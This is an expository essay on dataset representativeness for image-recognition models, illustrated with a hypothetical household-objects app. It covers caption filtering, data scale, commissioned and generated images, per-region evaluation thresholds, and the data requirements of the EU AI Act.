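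Every lesion in SONIC is benign, so a network can lower its loss by associating features of SONIC pictures, such as their lighting or framing, with harmless lesions. That association may not hold in other images. The researchers suggest that the difference in labels partly explains the drop. The drop is small, but it came from adding 77% more images from the same medical field.

A milder problem arises when extra images take up a limited budget. Zhang and colleagues found this when images from other countries replaced Canadian ones in training a model for American photographs. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* also cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which training on a subset worked better for a specific use than training on the full dataset. One way to find such a subset is to choose source countries by their distance from the target.

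A dataset built from a few sources allows a more direct check. *Representation Matters* describes removing one source at a time, retraining and measuring accuracy for every group. The app's developers could do this with their public sources and a few hundred labelled user images. They would then see whether, for example, a million product shots on white backgrounds made the app worse at finding kettles on cluttered worktops. Collections of billions of images come from too many sources for this test, so most of the evidence on them concerns the filters used to select images.

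### English-only captions

Makers of web-scale datasets often keep only images with English captions. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the resulting models. They trained SigLIP, which learns to match images and captions much as CLIP does, on three versions of a web dataset: one with only English captions, one with captions in all languages, and one with the same worldwide images but with their captions machine-translated into English. They trained three copies of each model, each on 10 billion image-caption pairs. The figures are average accuracies.

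| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes changed more than average accuracy did. The English-only model was right for 29.9% of photographs from homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4% from homes above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide images and translated captions, the gap was 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America but fell for Europe and North America, so part of the narrowing probably came from lower accuracy on photographs from rich homes.

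Pouget and colleagues call for an end to pretraining on English-filtered data. Their case is strong for landmarks, but on household objects, dropping the filter raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, within the variation between training runs. Clear gains appeared only after translation. Dropping the filter alone may have helped so little because the tests used English names for the objects, while much of the multilingual model's training was in other languages.

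The order of training also mattered. Models trained on worldwide data and then briefly on English data matched the English-only models on standard benchmarks and still did better on the diverse ones. Models that started with English data remained behind on the diverse tests even after fine-tuning on worldwide data. A developer choosing a pretrained model should ask what its first training set contained, since later fine-tuning may not make up for what that set lacked.

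### Translating before filtering

Filters that don't select by language can favour English too. A common one uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each caption fits its image and keeps the best-scoring pairs. If the scoring model learned mainly from English, it will give a good Turkish caption a low score.

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) filtered 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. About a third of the captions were in English, but English dominated the pairs that passed the filter. When they translated all the captions into English and filtered again, most of the selected pairs had originally been in other languages, and about a third of the selected images had not passed the first time.

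A CLIP model was trained on each selection, with the same amount of compute each time. The GeoDE figures are for the region where each model did worst.

| Training set | Pairs, in millions | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same images, captions translated after filtering | 25.6 | 30.4% | 66.8% |
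| Captions translated before filtering | 25.6 | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Filtered original and filtered translated captions together | 51.2 | 33.6% | 72.5% |

Translating the captions of images that had already passed the filter made the model worse, presumably because machine translation adds mistakes. Translation helped by changing which images passed. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the top 30% of pairs chosen before translation with the top 30% chosen after it, the selection made after translation raised accuracy on GeoDE by an average of 4.2 points, and by 5.5 points for Africa.

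Very few of the added captions were in African languages, and Europe had the second-largest gain. The model may have improved on African photographs because its training images showed more varied homes in general, rather than more African ones. If so, developers don't always need images from the region they are worried about.

ImageNet accuracy also rose for Nguyen and colleagues, but it fell when Pouget and colleagues used worldwide data. One likely reason is that their pools differed in size. After filtering, Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million English pairs, and the model saw each about eight times, so adding new images from elsewhere helped more than repeating the English ones further. Pouget and colleagues had a much larger collection, so worldwide images replaced English ones that the model had not yet seen.

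### From one billion to 100 billion images

If filters remove too much, developers could keep everything and rely on size. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* is the largest public test of this idea. Its researchers collected 100 billion image-caption pairs and removed harmful and private material, but did not filter for quality or language. They also drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, so training on the smallest dataset repeated each pair about 100 times. Any difference in results should therefore come from the variety of the data rather than the length of training.

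The study's main tables give error rates, while its breakdown by income and region gives accuracy. Here everything is accuracy, for the largest model:

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Guessing where Dollar Street photographs come from | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Naming objects in the poorest Dollar Street homes | 32.3% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
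| Naming objects in the richest Dollar Street homes | 64.5% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| Naming objects in African GeoDE photographs | 91.5% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Naming objects in European GeoDE photographs | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.3% |

The researchers conclude that training on 100 billion pairs improves results little on standard benchmarks but much more on tests of cultural diversity. The averages support this, but most of the improvement was in guessing where a photograph was taken. The last 90 billion pairs added 0.2 points to the score for naming objects in the poorest homes, compared with about two points for lower-middle-income homes and almost four for upper-middle-income ones.

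The study also reports that scale reduces the disparity between groups. On GeoDE, the gap between the best and worst regions did shrink in this model, from 3.6 to 2.7 points, but on Dollar Street the gap between rich and poor homes barely changed, from 32.2 points with the smallest dataset to 32.1 with the largest.

The researchers then tested quality filters by comparing three sets of 5 billion English pairs, one chosen at random, one with CLIP and one with their own scoring model. With a medium-sized model, the CLIP filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.7% to 76.1%, but increased the error on GeoDE from 6.2% to 7.2% and on Dollar Street from 49.4% to 51.4%. Their own filter increased the error on GeoDE to 7.5% but reduced it on Dollar Street to 47.1%.

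Both filters reduced the model's accuracy at guessing where Dollar Street photographs came from, from 27.5% with the random selection to 17.2% with the CLIP filter and 12.2% with the other. Filters evidently remove a lot of local detail, though their effect on naming household objects is smaller and less consistent. For the app, the effect on naming objects matters much more than the effect on guessing countries.

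In another experiment, the researchers gave more weight to seven rare languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, raising them from a combined 0.8% of the captions to 1% each. Maori started at 0.001%, so its importance weight was about 1,000. On average across the seven languages, the model got better at matching images with captions. The researchers describe this as consistent with *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), a later model trained on worldwide data.

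The benefits didn't extend to photographs of objects. With the full dataset, the error on African GeoDE images rose from 6.6% to 7.5%, and the error on Dollar Street barely changed. Raising a language's share of the data is evidently a poor substitute for raising the share of scenes its speakers see.

### Whether scale makes balancing unnecessary

The argument for scale is that a larger sample of the web contains more of everything. If one web picture in ten million shows a certain kind of stove, a billion pictures include about 100 and 100 billion include about 10,000. Nobody has to decide in advance which regions, rooms or objects to balance, and any combination of them takes longer to run out of images. This seems to work for groups that are already fairly well served, such as the people represented in GeoDE's African photographs, where the error rate fell by about a quarter between 1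 billion and 100 billion pairs.

But growth at constant proportions is a slow way to help a small group. To match its users' shares with 100,000 images, the app needs 30,000 from region C, which is 26,000 more than it has. If the developers kept drawing from the same sources, they would have to add 650,000 images to get those 26,000. Under the simplest version of the subgroup formula, where only a group's own images matter, collecting ten times as many images of every group would reduce every group's error by the same proportion. If region C's error rate was three times region A's before, it would still be three times as high afterwards.

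The results are worse for the poorest homes on Dollar Street, where a hundredfold increase in data raised accuracy by less than two points. Some of the errors come from labels that don't fit the pictures, which more data would not correct. The models were also small by current standards, at up to about 600 million parameters, and a larger one might learn more from the rare images. But this is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that the composition of the data still matters most for the worst-served groups.

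A small set of well-matched images seems to help more. Richards and colleagues, for example, closed about two thirds of the gap between regions by retraining one layer on part of Dollar Street. The app's developers should probably start with a model pretrained on worldwide data, fine-tune it on their 100,000 images with moderate weights, and put the effort they save into getting more photographs from region C.

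## Collecting the images that public datasets lack

When a scene is missing from a dataset or appears in only a few photographs, weighting can't make up for it, so developers need new photographs.

Even datasets built for geographic diversity have many gaps. In *Annotations on a Budget* (2024), Ignat, Bai and colleagues pooled two such datasets, GeoDE and Dollar Street, and sorted the photographs by country and topic, such as "toothbrush" or "cooking pot". Of the 4,830 country-topic combinations, 3,329 had fewer than ten photographs.

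### Searching the web first

A targeted search is worth trying before paying for photographs. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of gathering images of Southeast Asian cultures. Contributors took 85 days to supply about 10,000 photographs, of which at least 89% were relevant. Software took four days to filter about 1.28 billion web images, keeping those whose embeddings resembled reference photographs from the region. About 1.27 million remained after duplicates were removed, and in test samples about 85% of the images that passed the filter were relevant.

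This filter examines the picture, so it can find a kitchen even if the caption doesn't mention a location. But it finds only images that resemble the references, so if no reference shows a charcoal stove, it may well discard images that do. The comparison also measured the images' relevance, not the accuracy of a model trained on them.

### Whom to ask

In 2022 the GeoDE team commissioned photographs through the company Appen, which paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 types of object. The resulting 61,940 images are spread roughly evenly over Africa, Central and South America, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. Most of each region's images come from three or four countries, which the team chose partly because Appen had workers there.

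GeoDE's contributors were therefore drawn from Appen's workforce, which is not a random sample of residents. According to GeoDE's datasheet, a standard form describing how the dataset was made, every contributor had a smartphone and the dataset lacks economic diversity. The six regions do not include South Asia, where about a quarter of the world's people live.

Recruiting volunteers introduces its own biases. Cahyawijaya and colleagues advertised through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, and offered co-authorship to people who contributed enough. They received far more photographs from Indonesia and Singapore than from Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, even though their points system favoured countries where they expected few contributors.

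For the household-objects app, requiring contributors to have a smartphone excludes no users, since they all have one. The developers could start with users in region C, set quotas for income and for urban and rural users, and also recruit people who have given up on the app.

### What to request

The GeoDE team searched existing datasets for objects that look different around the world. It trained a model without a region's photographs and checked which objects the model then recognised much less well there. It also tested whether software could tell the region from a picture of an object, and whether pictures of the same object clustered by region. The team then merged and pruned the candidates to get 20 indoor and 20 outdoor object types.

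Because the team chose objects for their variation, accuracy gaps on these 40 types may be larger than on household objects in general. The search also could not find objects missing from the existing datasets.

The wording of a request also affects which photos people send. GeoDE received too few photos of stoves until the team defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction." With that definition, someone who cooks on charcoal could reasonably conclude that their stove didn't count. The app's developers would do better to ask for "whatever you cook on".

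### Preventing staged and duplicate pictures

GeoDE accepted only new photographs taken in Appen's app, which made it harder to submit pictures found online. Each task called for up to three photographs of different objects of the same type, rather than one object from three angles. Contributors supplied fewer than 14 images each on average. Appen's staff checked every image by hand.

Software can help find duplicates, but a person should check them before it deletes any. Cahyawijaya and colleagues examined the 50 pairs of images that each of four methods rated most alike. The best method's pairs were real duplicates 59% of the time, compared with 2% for perceptual hashing, which compares compact fingerprints of images. Some false matches could show different stoves of the same rare kind, and a developer needs those pictures.

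The instructions also made the photographs tidier than ordinary ones by requiring objects to be well lit, in focus and unobstructed, and to fill at least a quarter of the picture. This makes labelling easier, but it excludes the dark and cluttered scenes that are common among models' errors on photographs from poorer homes. The app's developers could instead ask people to leave the object where it is and photograph it as if they wanted the app to name it.

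### Labelling across cultures

In GeoDE, the requested object type becomes the label once a checker confirms that the picture shows it. This works for chairs, but a straw mat submitted as a bed would be labeled "bed" rather than "straw mat".

Nwatu and colleagues kept Dollar Street's original topic labels and added the name of the object and its function. Three people from each of seven countries reviewed the descriptions of function and accepted 90% of them. Function can't replace the name, since the same type of bowl might be used for food or for washing clothes. A fixed list of names would also be too narrow, because 34 of the 100 rare objects the researchers looked up in seven datasets were in none of the category lists.

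Cahyawijaya and colleagues had contributors caption each image in both English and their native language. At least two validators then judged each image and its caption, and a further validator joined if they disagreed too much. The app's developers could ask contributors for each object's local name and use, and have two other people from the region check the answers.

### Consent and personal information

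The GeoDE team got contributors' explicit permission to use their photographs for machine learning. It asked them not to photograph people or number plates, and only 0.78% of the images contained identifiable information. At that rate, 26,000 new photographs would include about 200 that needed editing or removal. Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked contributors to blur faces, number plates and house addresses before uploading, which is safer because contributors never upload the unblurred originals.

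A photograph can also identify a household without showing anyone. GeoDE's datasheet lists GPS coordinates among the data stored with each image, and the object types include houses, front doors and medicine. Yet the datasheet describes the dataset as unrelated to people, marks the question about withdrawing consent as not applicable and reports no ethics review. The app's developers could store only the region rather than coordinates, check medicine packets for names, and keep a private record of who sent each photograph so that they can delete a person's photographs on request.

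### What the photographs cost

GeoDE cost $1.08 per image, including pay and quality checks but not the researchers' time. The datasheet gives a total of $54,000, or about $0.87 per image. At the higher price, the 26,000 photographs the app lacks from region C would cost about $28,000.

Commissioning images is especially efficient for rare objects. The developers would have to look through about 400,000 random user images to find 200 of charcoal stoves. Requesting 200 from stove owners would cost $216 at the same price, plus the expense of finding the owners.

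Images can be much more expensive to collect in specialised sectors. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) needed photographs of injuries for a robot that assesses casualties. They photographed actors and medical dummies with realistic make-up, and about four hours of preparation and photography typically produced only 8 to 16 usable images.

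### What GeoDE's photographs add

A classifier could tell GeoDE images from ImageNet images 96.0% of the time and from the Flickr photographs in Geo-YFCC 96.3% of the time. Differences in image resolution and in the mix of objects could explain much of this. But the GeoDE and Flickr photographs still differed clearly in plots of embeddings for the same object and region. The embeddings of GeoDE and Dollar Street images overlapped more. The stoves in GeoDE also looked more used than those in ImageNet, perhaps because few people post pictures of worn stoves.

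The team tested whether the new photographs improve accuracy by retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network. They trained one version on 38,353 ImageNet images and another on the same number of images, 29,820 of them from GeoDE. The table shows both versions' accuracy on GeoDE photographs held back from training.

| Region | ImageNet only | With GeoDE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
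| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% | 23.1 |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% | 20.5 |
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% | 20.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% | 19.2 |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% | 18.8 |
| Average | 66.9% | 87.8% | 20.9 |

The gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3, but accuracy on European photographs also rose by 20 points. Most of the gain probably comes from learning what commissioned phone photographs look like, rather than from geography. In a separate test, adding one region's images helped that region more than it helped Europe, so the regional content also has some effect.

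Dollar Street provides a fairer test because other people took its photographs. On 13 shared object types, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, but it fell from 89% to 85% on stoves and from 76% to 68% on dustbins, so a more diverse dataset can apparently make a model worse at particular objects.

Equal numbers of images from six regions make the regions easier to compare, but don't match any actual user base. A developer can reweight the regions to match its users, but the dataset still doesn't show how often people photograph each object, because contributors took the pictures on request.

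### Gains from a few hundred images

No published experiment seems to have compared all the ways of filling a gap on the same geographic or industrial problem, so it is hard to rank them by value per image. The GeoDE team measured how many images from one dataset can replace those from another. For recognising 13 types of object in Dollar Street, 250 Dollar Street photographs were as useful as 3,000 from GeoDE. For recognising them in GeoDE, even 4,788 Dollar Street photographs were less useful than 250 from GeoDE.

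The team takes this as evidence that a GeoDE image is more valuable. The more practical lesson is that a few hundred images from the target can help a model as much as thousands from a related source. The app's developers should therefore start by fine-tuning on whatever labelled photographs they can get from users in region C. Just ten examples per class brought large gains on the specialised images of Roboflow100-VL.

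Developers can also supply examples at the time of use, without retraining the model. Five images per object nearly closed the gap for blind users' assistive devices when each device was shown alone, but not when it was shown in clutter. Putting examples in an assistant's prompt has less predictable results. *VULCA-Bench* (2026) reports that sample critiques lowered four models' scores for discussing Chinese and Western art. But the models already scored between 0.985 and 1.000 without examples, which left almost no room for improvement, and writing about art is very different from naming everyday objects.

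### Choosing which images to label first

Developers with plenty of photographs but little money for labels can start by labelling the photographs least like their training data. Ignat and colleagues took the 1,501 combinations of country and topic that had at least ten photographs. They averaged the embeddings for each combination and compared each average with those for the same topic in ImageNet and LAION, a web-scale dataset. For 422 combinations, the similarity was below average with all three networks they used. Labelling only these would cut the work by more than two thirds, though their training experiment did not test whether doing so gives the best accuracy for the money.

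That experiment tested whether photographs from one country can replace missing ones from another. A classifier trained with all the photographs from the target countries was right 91.1% of the time. When the researchers replaced some of them, photographs from countries where the object looked similar worked best. When half or more were missing, adding photographs from dissimilar countries or from the web could be worse than adding nothing.

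Geographic distance is a poor predictor of how similar two countries' photographs look. The correlation between distance and visual similarity was −0.01, and Tunisia's photographs were more like Bolivia's than Austria's. Countries also have to be matched separately for each object, since hats look much the same everywhere but religious buildings do not. Embeddings include the background too, so the same toothbrush can seem different when it hangs from a tree.

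### Generated pictures of a country

An image generator can produce thousands of pictures of region C cheaply. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how varied such pictures are. Four generators each made 250 images of each of ten subjects, such as houses and stoves, in each of 16 countries, 160,000 in total. Language models wrote questions about the subjects and backgrounds, such as whether a roof is flat or sloped, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them for each image. In a check on 240 questions, 86% of its answers matched people's.

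If a question has K possible answers, and H is the Shannon entropy of their shares, the diversity score is

D = (exp(H) − 1) / (K − 1)

The score is 0 if every image gets the same answer and 1 if all possible answers are equally common. With five possible wall materials, a set in which half the houses are brick and half are stone scores (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25.

The generated images averaged 0.44 for the subjects and 0.31 for the backgrounds, compared with 0.60 and 0.42 for GeoDE. In the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses had stone walls. Across the generators, 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road. Newer generators were no better. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.51 for the subjects, and version 3.5 scored 0.40. The scenes in FLUX.1's images looked the richest and best maintained but varied little.

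A low score can be correct, because a country where nearly all houses are brick should score low for wall material. The prompts were also simple, like "a photo of a house in Egypt". Asking for particular materials and settings would probably produce more variety, but developers would have to know which ones to ask for. All four generators date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

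Generated pictures can also be wrong. Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people rate pictures of Southeast Asian food, landmarks and traditions for correctness on a three-point scale. No generator averaged above 1.5 in any category, while real photographs scored close to 3.

### Training on generated images

Adding generated images to a training set can make a model worse at recognizing the rare classes they were meant to help with. Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, trained five models to map land use from aerial images. When they added 804 generated images to 804 real ones, the average intersection over union fell in all five models, from 0.511 to 0.497 overall. For rivers, one of these rare classes, it fell from 0.313 to 0.256. Rivers appeared about twice as often in the generated images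 as in the real ones, but as broken, dark blobs. Training time stayed the same, so less of it went to real images, which may account for part of the decline.

In the injury study, Zhang and colleagues compared several generators with AugMix, which makes randomly altered copies of real photographs. No generator was consistently better than AugMix. Images from OpenAI's generator gave the best result for severe bleeding, at 82.5%, but only 47.0% for torso injuries, where guessing would score 50%. Classifiers trained on real photographs also recognised hand-picked generated injuries more easily than real ones, which suggests that the generators mostly made typical cases. On photographs of welds, AugMix scored 80.5% and the generators between 75.4% and 77.8%. The injury dataset had only 362 real photographs, and the researchers did not fully tune each generator, so better results may be possible.

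Other experiments report gains. In *MorphGen* (2025), adding generated images to real ones raised accuracy at classifying microscope images of cells from 67.7% to 71.2%, though training on generated images alone gave 54%. *TerraDiT-Ω* (2026) reports improvements on four tasks with satellite images, including a rise in a road-mapping score from 73.6 to 74.6. Its generated images followed layouts taken from real images and then flipped or rotated. In Kathmandu, the generator had to produce the layouts too, and Parajuli and colleagues traced most of the mismatch between its images and their labels to that step. But even with layouts from real images, detectors in *GeoGrain* (2026) trained only on generated aerial images did worse than detectors trained on the same number of real ones.

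Filtering generated images may also help. For *CultureCLIP*, a vision-language model rejected about 26,000 of 100,000 generated pictures of food, clothing, buildings and other cultural subjects. Training CLIP on the rest, with detailed captions and pairs of easily confused concepts, improved results on cultural tests by up to 5.49%. But human experts rated the remaining pictures of architecture only 2.9 out of 5 on average for cultural accuracy, so an automatic filter can miss many mistakes.

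The app's developers would probably be safest using a generator to vary the lighting and background in real photographs of charcoal stoves. In the injury study, methods that altered real photographs generally did better than those that created images from scratch. The developers should keep the generated images only if they improve accuracy on real photographs from users.

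## Deciding whether the match is good enough to deploy

Distance measures are useful as early warnings, but the decision to deploy should depend on the model's accuracy on a random sample of user images with checked labels.

### Accuracy in the users' mix

Suppose after rebalancing and fine-tuning, the household-objects app correctly names 90% of photographs from region A, 82% from region B and 70% from region C. Its overall accuracy depends on how common each region's photographs are. Weighted by the dataset's shares, it is 0.74 × 90 + 0.22 × 82 + 0.04 × 70, or 87.4%. Weighted by the users' shares, it is 0.30 × 90 + 0.40 × 82 + 0.30 × 70, or 80.8%. Users would see about 19 errors in every 100 photographs, rather than the 13 calculated from the dataset's shares.

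The mix also affects which improvements seem worthwhile. A five-point gain in accuracy in region A raises average accuracy on the dataset by 3.7 points, while the same gain in region C raises it by only 0.2. Either gain would raise average accuracy among users by 1.5 points. Developers who compare versions of the app on held-back public images would therefore tend to keep versions that help region A, even when another version would help users more.

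### How many images to test

Developers need a separate score for each slice, a subset of images that share a property such as region or lighting. To find how many test images each slice needs, they can use the earlier formula for estimating the share of kitchens, replacing the share with accuracy. For region C, with an accuracy of 70% and a margin of three points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03², or about 900 images. Region B needs about 630 and region A about 380, because their accuracies are closer to 100% and so vary less from sample to sample. These figures assume one photograph per person.

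With these 1,900 or so images, the developers can also estimate the app's average accuracy for its users to within about 1.8 points, so the true figure is probably between 79.0% and 82.6%. If they require at least 80%, the estimate is high enough, but the true accuracy could be slightly below 80%. Reducing the margin of error to 0.8 points would take about 9,000 images.

Rare objects need their own test. A sample of 1,900 user images would contain about one charcoal stove, far too few to estimate how accurately the app recognises them. Two hundred commissioned photographs of stoves would give an estimate to within six or seven percentage points. The developers should report this result separately, because adding the photographs to the main sample would make stoves far too common in it.

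### An average or a minimum for every slice

A threshold for average accuracy limits the total number of errors, which is reasonable if all errors do about the same harm. But it lets good results in one region offset bad ones in another. With a required average of 80%, the app could launch even though people in region C would get a wrong answer for three photographs in ten.

Setting a minimum for the worst slice prevents this. If the developers require at least 75% in every region, the app misses that minimum in region C, where even the upper end of the margin of error is 73%.

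Minimum scores are harder to apply to many small slices, because the lowest score is partly due to bad luck. If the true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 slices and developers test 100 images from each, the lowest score will typically be about 72%. With 900 images per slice, it will be about 77%. Developers should choose a few slices in advance and retest an apparent failure on new images before acting on it.

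The app's developers could reasonably use both thresholds, with a stricter minimum for objects such as medicines, where a mix-up could hurt someone, than for kettles and jugs, where it is only a nuisance. They should set the thresholds before they see any results, or they will be tempted to choose numbers that the app already meets.

### When a public test set flatters

A public benchmark can be a poor substitute for user images even if nobody has trained on its pictures. *X Marks the Spot* (Wei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from geolocation, the task of working out where a photograph was taken. It introduces a model called DIG and compares it with earlier methods on several test sets.

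One of these, YFCC4k, has about 4,000 Flickr photographs, of which 77% come from North America and Europe and 1.7% from Africa. The Flickr collections used for training have nearly the same geographic mix. The OSV-5M test set has 210,000 street-level images, of which 39% come from North America and Europe and 17% from Africa. A model that failed on every African image would lose at most 1.7 points of accuracy on YFCC4k but up to 17 on OSV-5M. YFCC4k has only about 70 African photographs, so an accuracy of around 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

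The table compares three methods at roughly matching levels of detail. HierLoc picks a location from a stored set, while LocDiff and DIG generate one.

| Method | YFCC4k, within 200 km | YFCC4k, within 750 km | OSV-5M, right region | OSV-5M, right country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HierLoc | 43.3% | 61.7% | 55.0% | 82.9% |
| LocDiff | 46.7% | 65.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% |
| DIG | 45.0% | 63.4% | 60.1% | 83.4% |

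A developer who relied on YFCC4k would choose LocDiff, which comes last of the three on OSV-5M. Geography may explain the different rankings, but so may the amount of training data. Researchers train these models separately for each benchmark, and for YFCC4k LocDiff had 48 million training photographs, about ten times as many as the other two. When Wei and colleagues trained DIG on 44 million photographs, it overtook LocDiff on YFCC4k as well.

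It also matters how close the test photographs are to the training photographs. About 94% of the YFCC4k photographs were taken within a kilometre of a photograph in the smaller Flickr training set, because people photograph the same landmarks. The figure is 0.1% for OSV-5M, which was built to keep training and test images apart. A method can therefore do well on YFCC4k by finding a similar training photograph and copying its location. DIG placed 17.5% of YFCC4k photographs within a kilometre of the right spot, but fewer than 0.3% of OSV-5M images. Copying probably explains only part of that difference, because landmarks are also easier to place exactly than ordinary roads.

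At the country level, all three methods score lower on YFCC4k than on OSV-5M, perhaps because a photograph of a café menu contains fewer clues than a street view. So YFCC4k doesn't inflate every score, but a developer can't safely use it to rank the methods or to estimate their accuracy in places that few Flickr users photograph.

The app's held-back images share the training set's geography and may show the same kitchens. Putting all of a household's photographs on the same side of the split would fix the overlap in kitchens, and weighting by region would partly correct for the geography.

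### What European law requires

EU law will require representative data for some vision systems. Article 10 of the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must also take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the provider intends the system to be used.

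Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" and doesn't specify whether the standard is reflection or coverage. It ties the requirement to the system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system sold only for German hospitals would not need images from Brazilian ones. A combination of datasets can meet the requirement, so a provider may fill the gaps in a public dataset with its own images. Providers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. A separate article requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds."

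These rules apply only to high-risk systems. A vision system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recognising people remotely by their faces or inferring their emotions. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I. Software that reads X-rays, for example, can qualify as a medical device under those laws.

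Many of the factory systems described earlier probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because software used only for quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The household-objects app is probably exempt too, though its developers could still use Article 10 as a checklist.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Machinery will follow its own sector's law, to which the European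 Commission must add equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly because the supporting technical standards were late. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the standards on dataset quality (prEN 18284) and on evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281) as under development. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says the dataset standard will define metrics for representativeness. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* outlined a June 2025 draft with a chapter that covers keeping test data independent.

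EN 18286, a standard on quality management, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and its effective date as 14 October 2026. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so developers still have no official figure for how closely a dataset must match their users' images.

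### When nobody knows the full range of images

Some safety engineers doubt that anyone could supply such a figure for images. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, examined what it would take to certify machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars. They argue that nobody can show that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is distributed. They consider representativeness uncertain at best, and perhaps impossible, for recognising objects in an open environment.

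This argument is too strong for a random sample of stored user images, because a random draw limits the likely error even if nobody knows the distribution beforehand. That is why 900 photographs are enough to measure accuracy in region C. But the argument applies to public training data, which nobody drew at random from the users' images. It also applies before launch, when there are no user images to sample, and to whatever users will photograph next year.

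Developers can estimate how much variety they have yet to see. Delseny and colleagues mention a method from ecology, in which researchers keep sampling until they stop finding new species. A related rule, from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 95 kinds of object appear only once among 1,900 photographs, the chance that the next photograph will show a new kind is about 5%.

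Safety engineers respond to this uncertainty by writing down the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions under which it is designed to work, and restricting where people may use it if they don't fully know those conditions. Delseny and colleagues say that sampling by known factors such as age and body size can reduce some of the bias in mammogram datasets, because mammograms all show the same part of the body and vary mainly with such factors. They see little hope for video of open scenes without severe restrictions.

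In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) recommend that developers list the variables that describe the domain, such as brightness, weather, viewing angle and distance, and make sure each situation has enough images. Test images should show these situations in the proportions expected in use and come from the same kind of camera and processing as the images the model will receive. Training images may include extra examples of difficult or critical situations, such as an aircraft's take-off and landing.

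Members of the certification group disagreed about whether to require only test data to be representative. Relaxing the requirement for training data removes one level of checking, and developers could discover a weak dataset late, when fixing it costs more. Article 10 requires both training and test data to be representative.

For the household-objects app, the domain might be "one household object, indoors, in regions A and B, in enough light, excluding medicines". The app can measure brightness and look up the phone's region, so it can enforce those two limits. It can't reliably exclude medicines if it sometimes fails to recognise them. A limit stated only in the instructions gives less protection, since many users won't read it.

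### What to do when a slice fails

Before changing the app, the developers should check that region C's test labels match the photographs. If the failure is real, they can leave region C out, have the app give no answer when its confidence is low, send those photographs to a person, or collect more training images.

Suppose the app declines to name 20% of the photographs from region C and names 80% of the rest correctly. Suppose also that a human helper would correctly name 95% of the declined ones, and that more training images would raise the app's accuracy in region C to 80%. The table shows what would happen to all the photographs that users in the three regions want to send.

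| Choice | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch everywhere unchanged | 80.8% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Leave out region C | 59.8% | 10.2% | 30.0% |
| Decline when unsure in region C | 79.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Pass those photographs to a person | 84.7% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Collect more images from region C | 83.8% | 16.2% | 0% |

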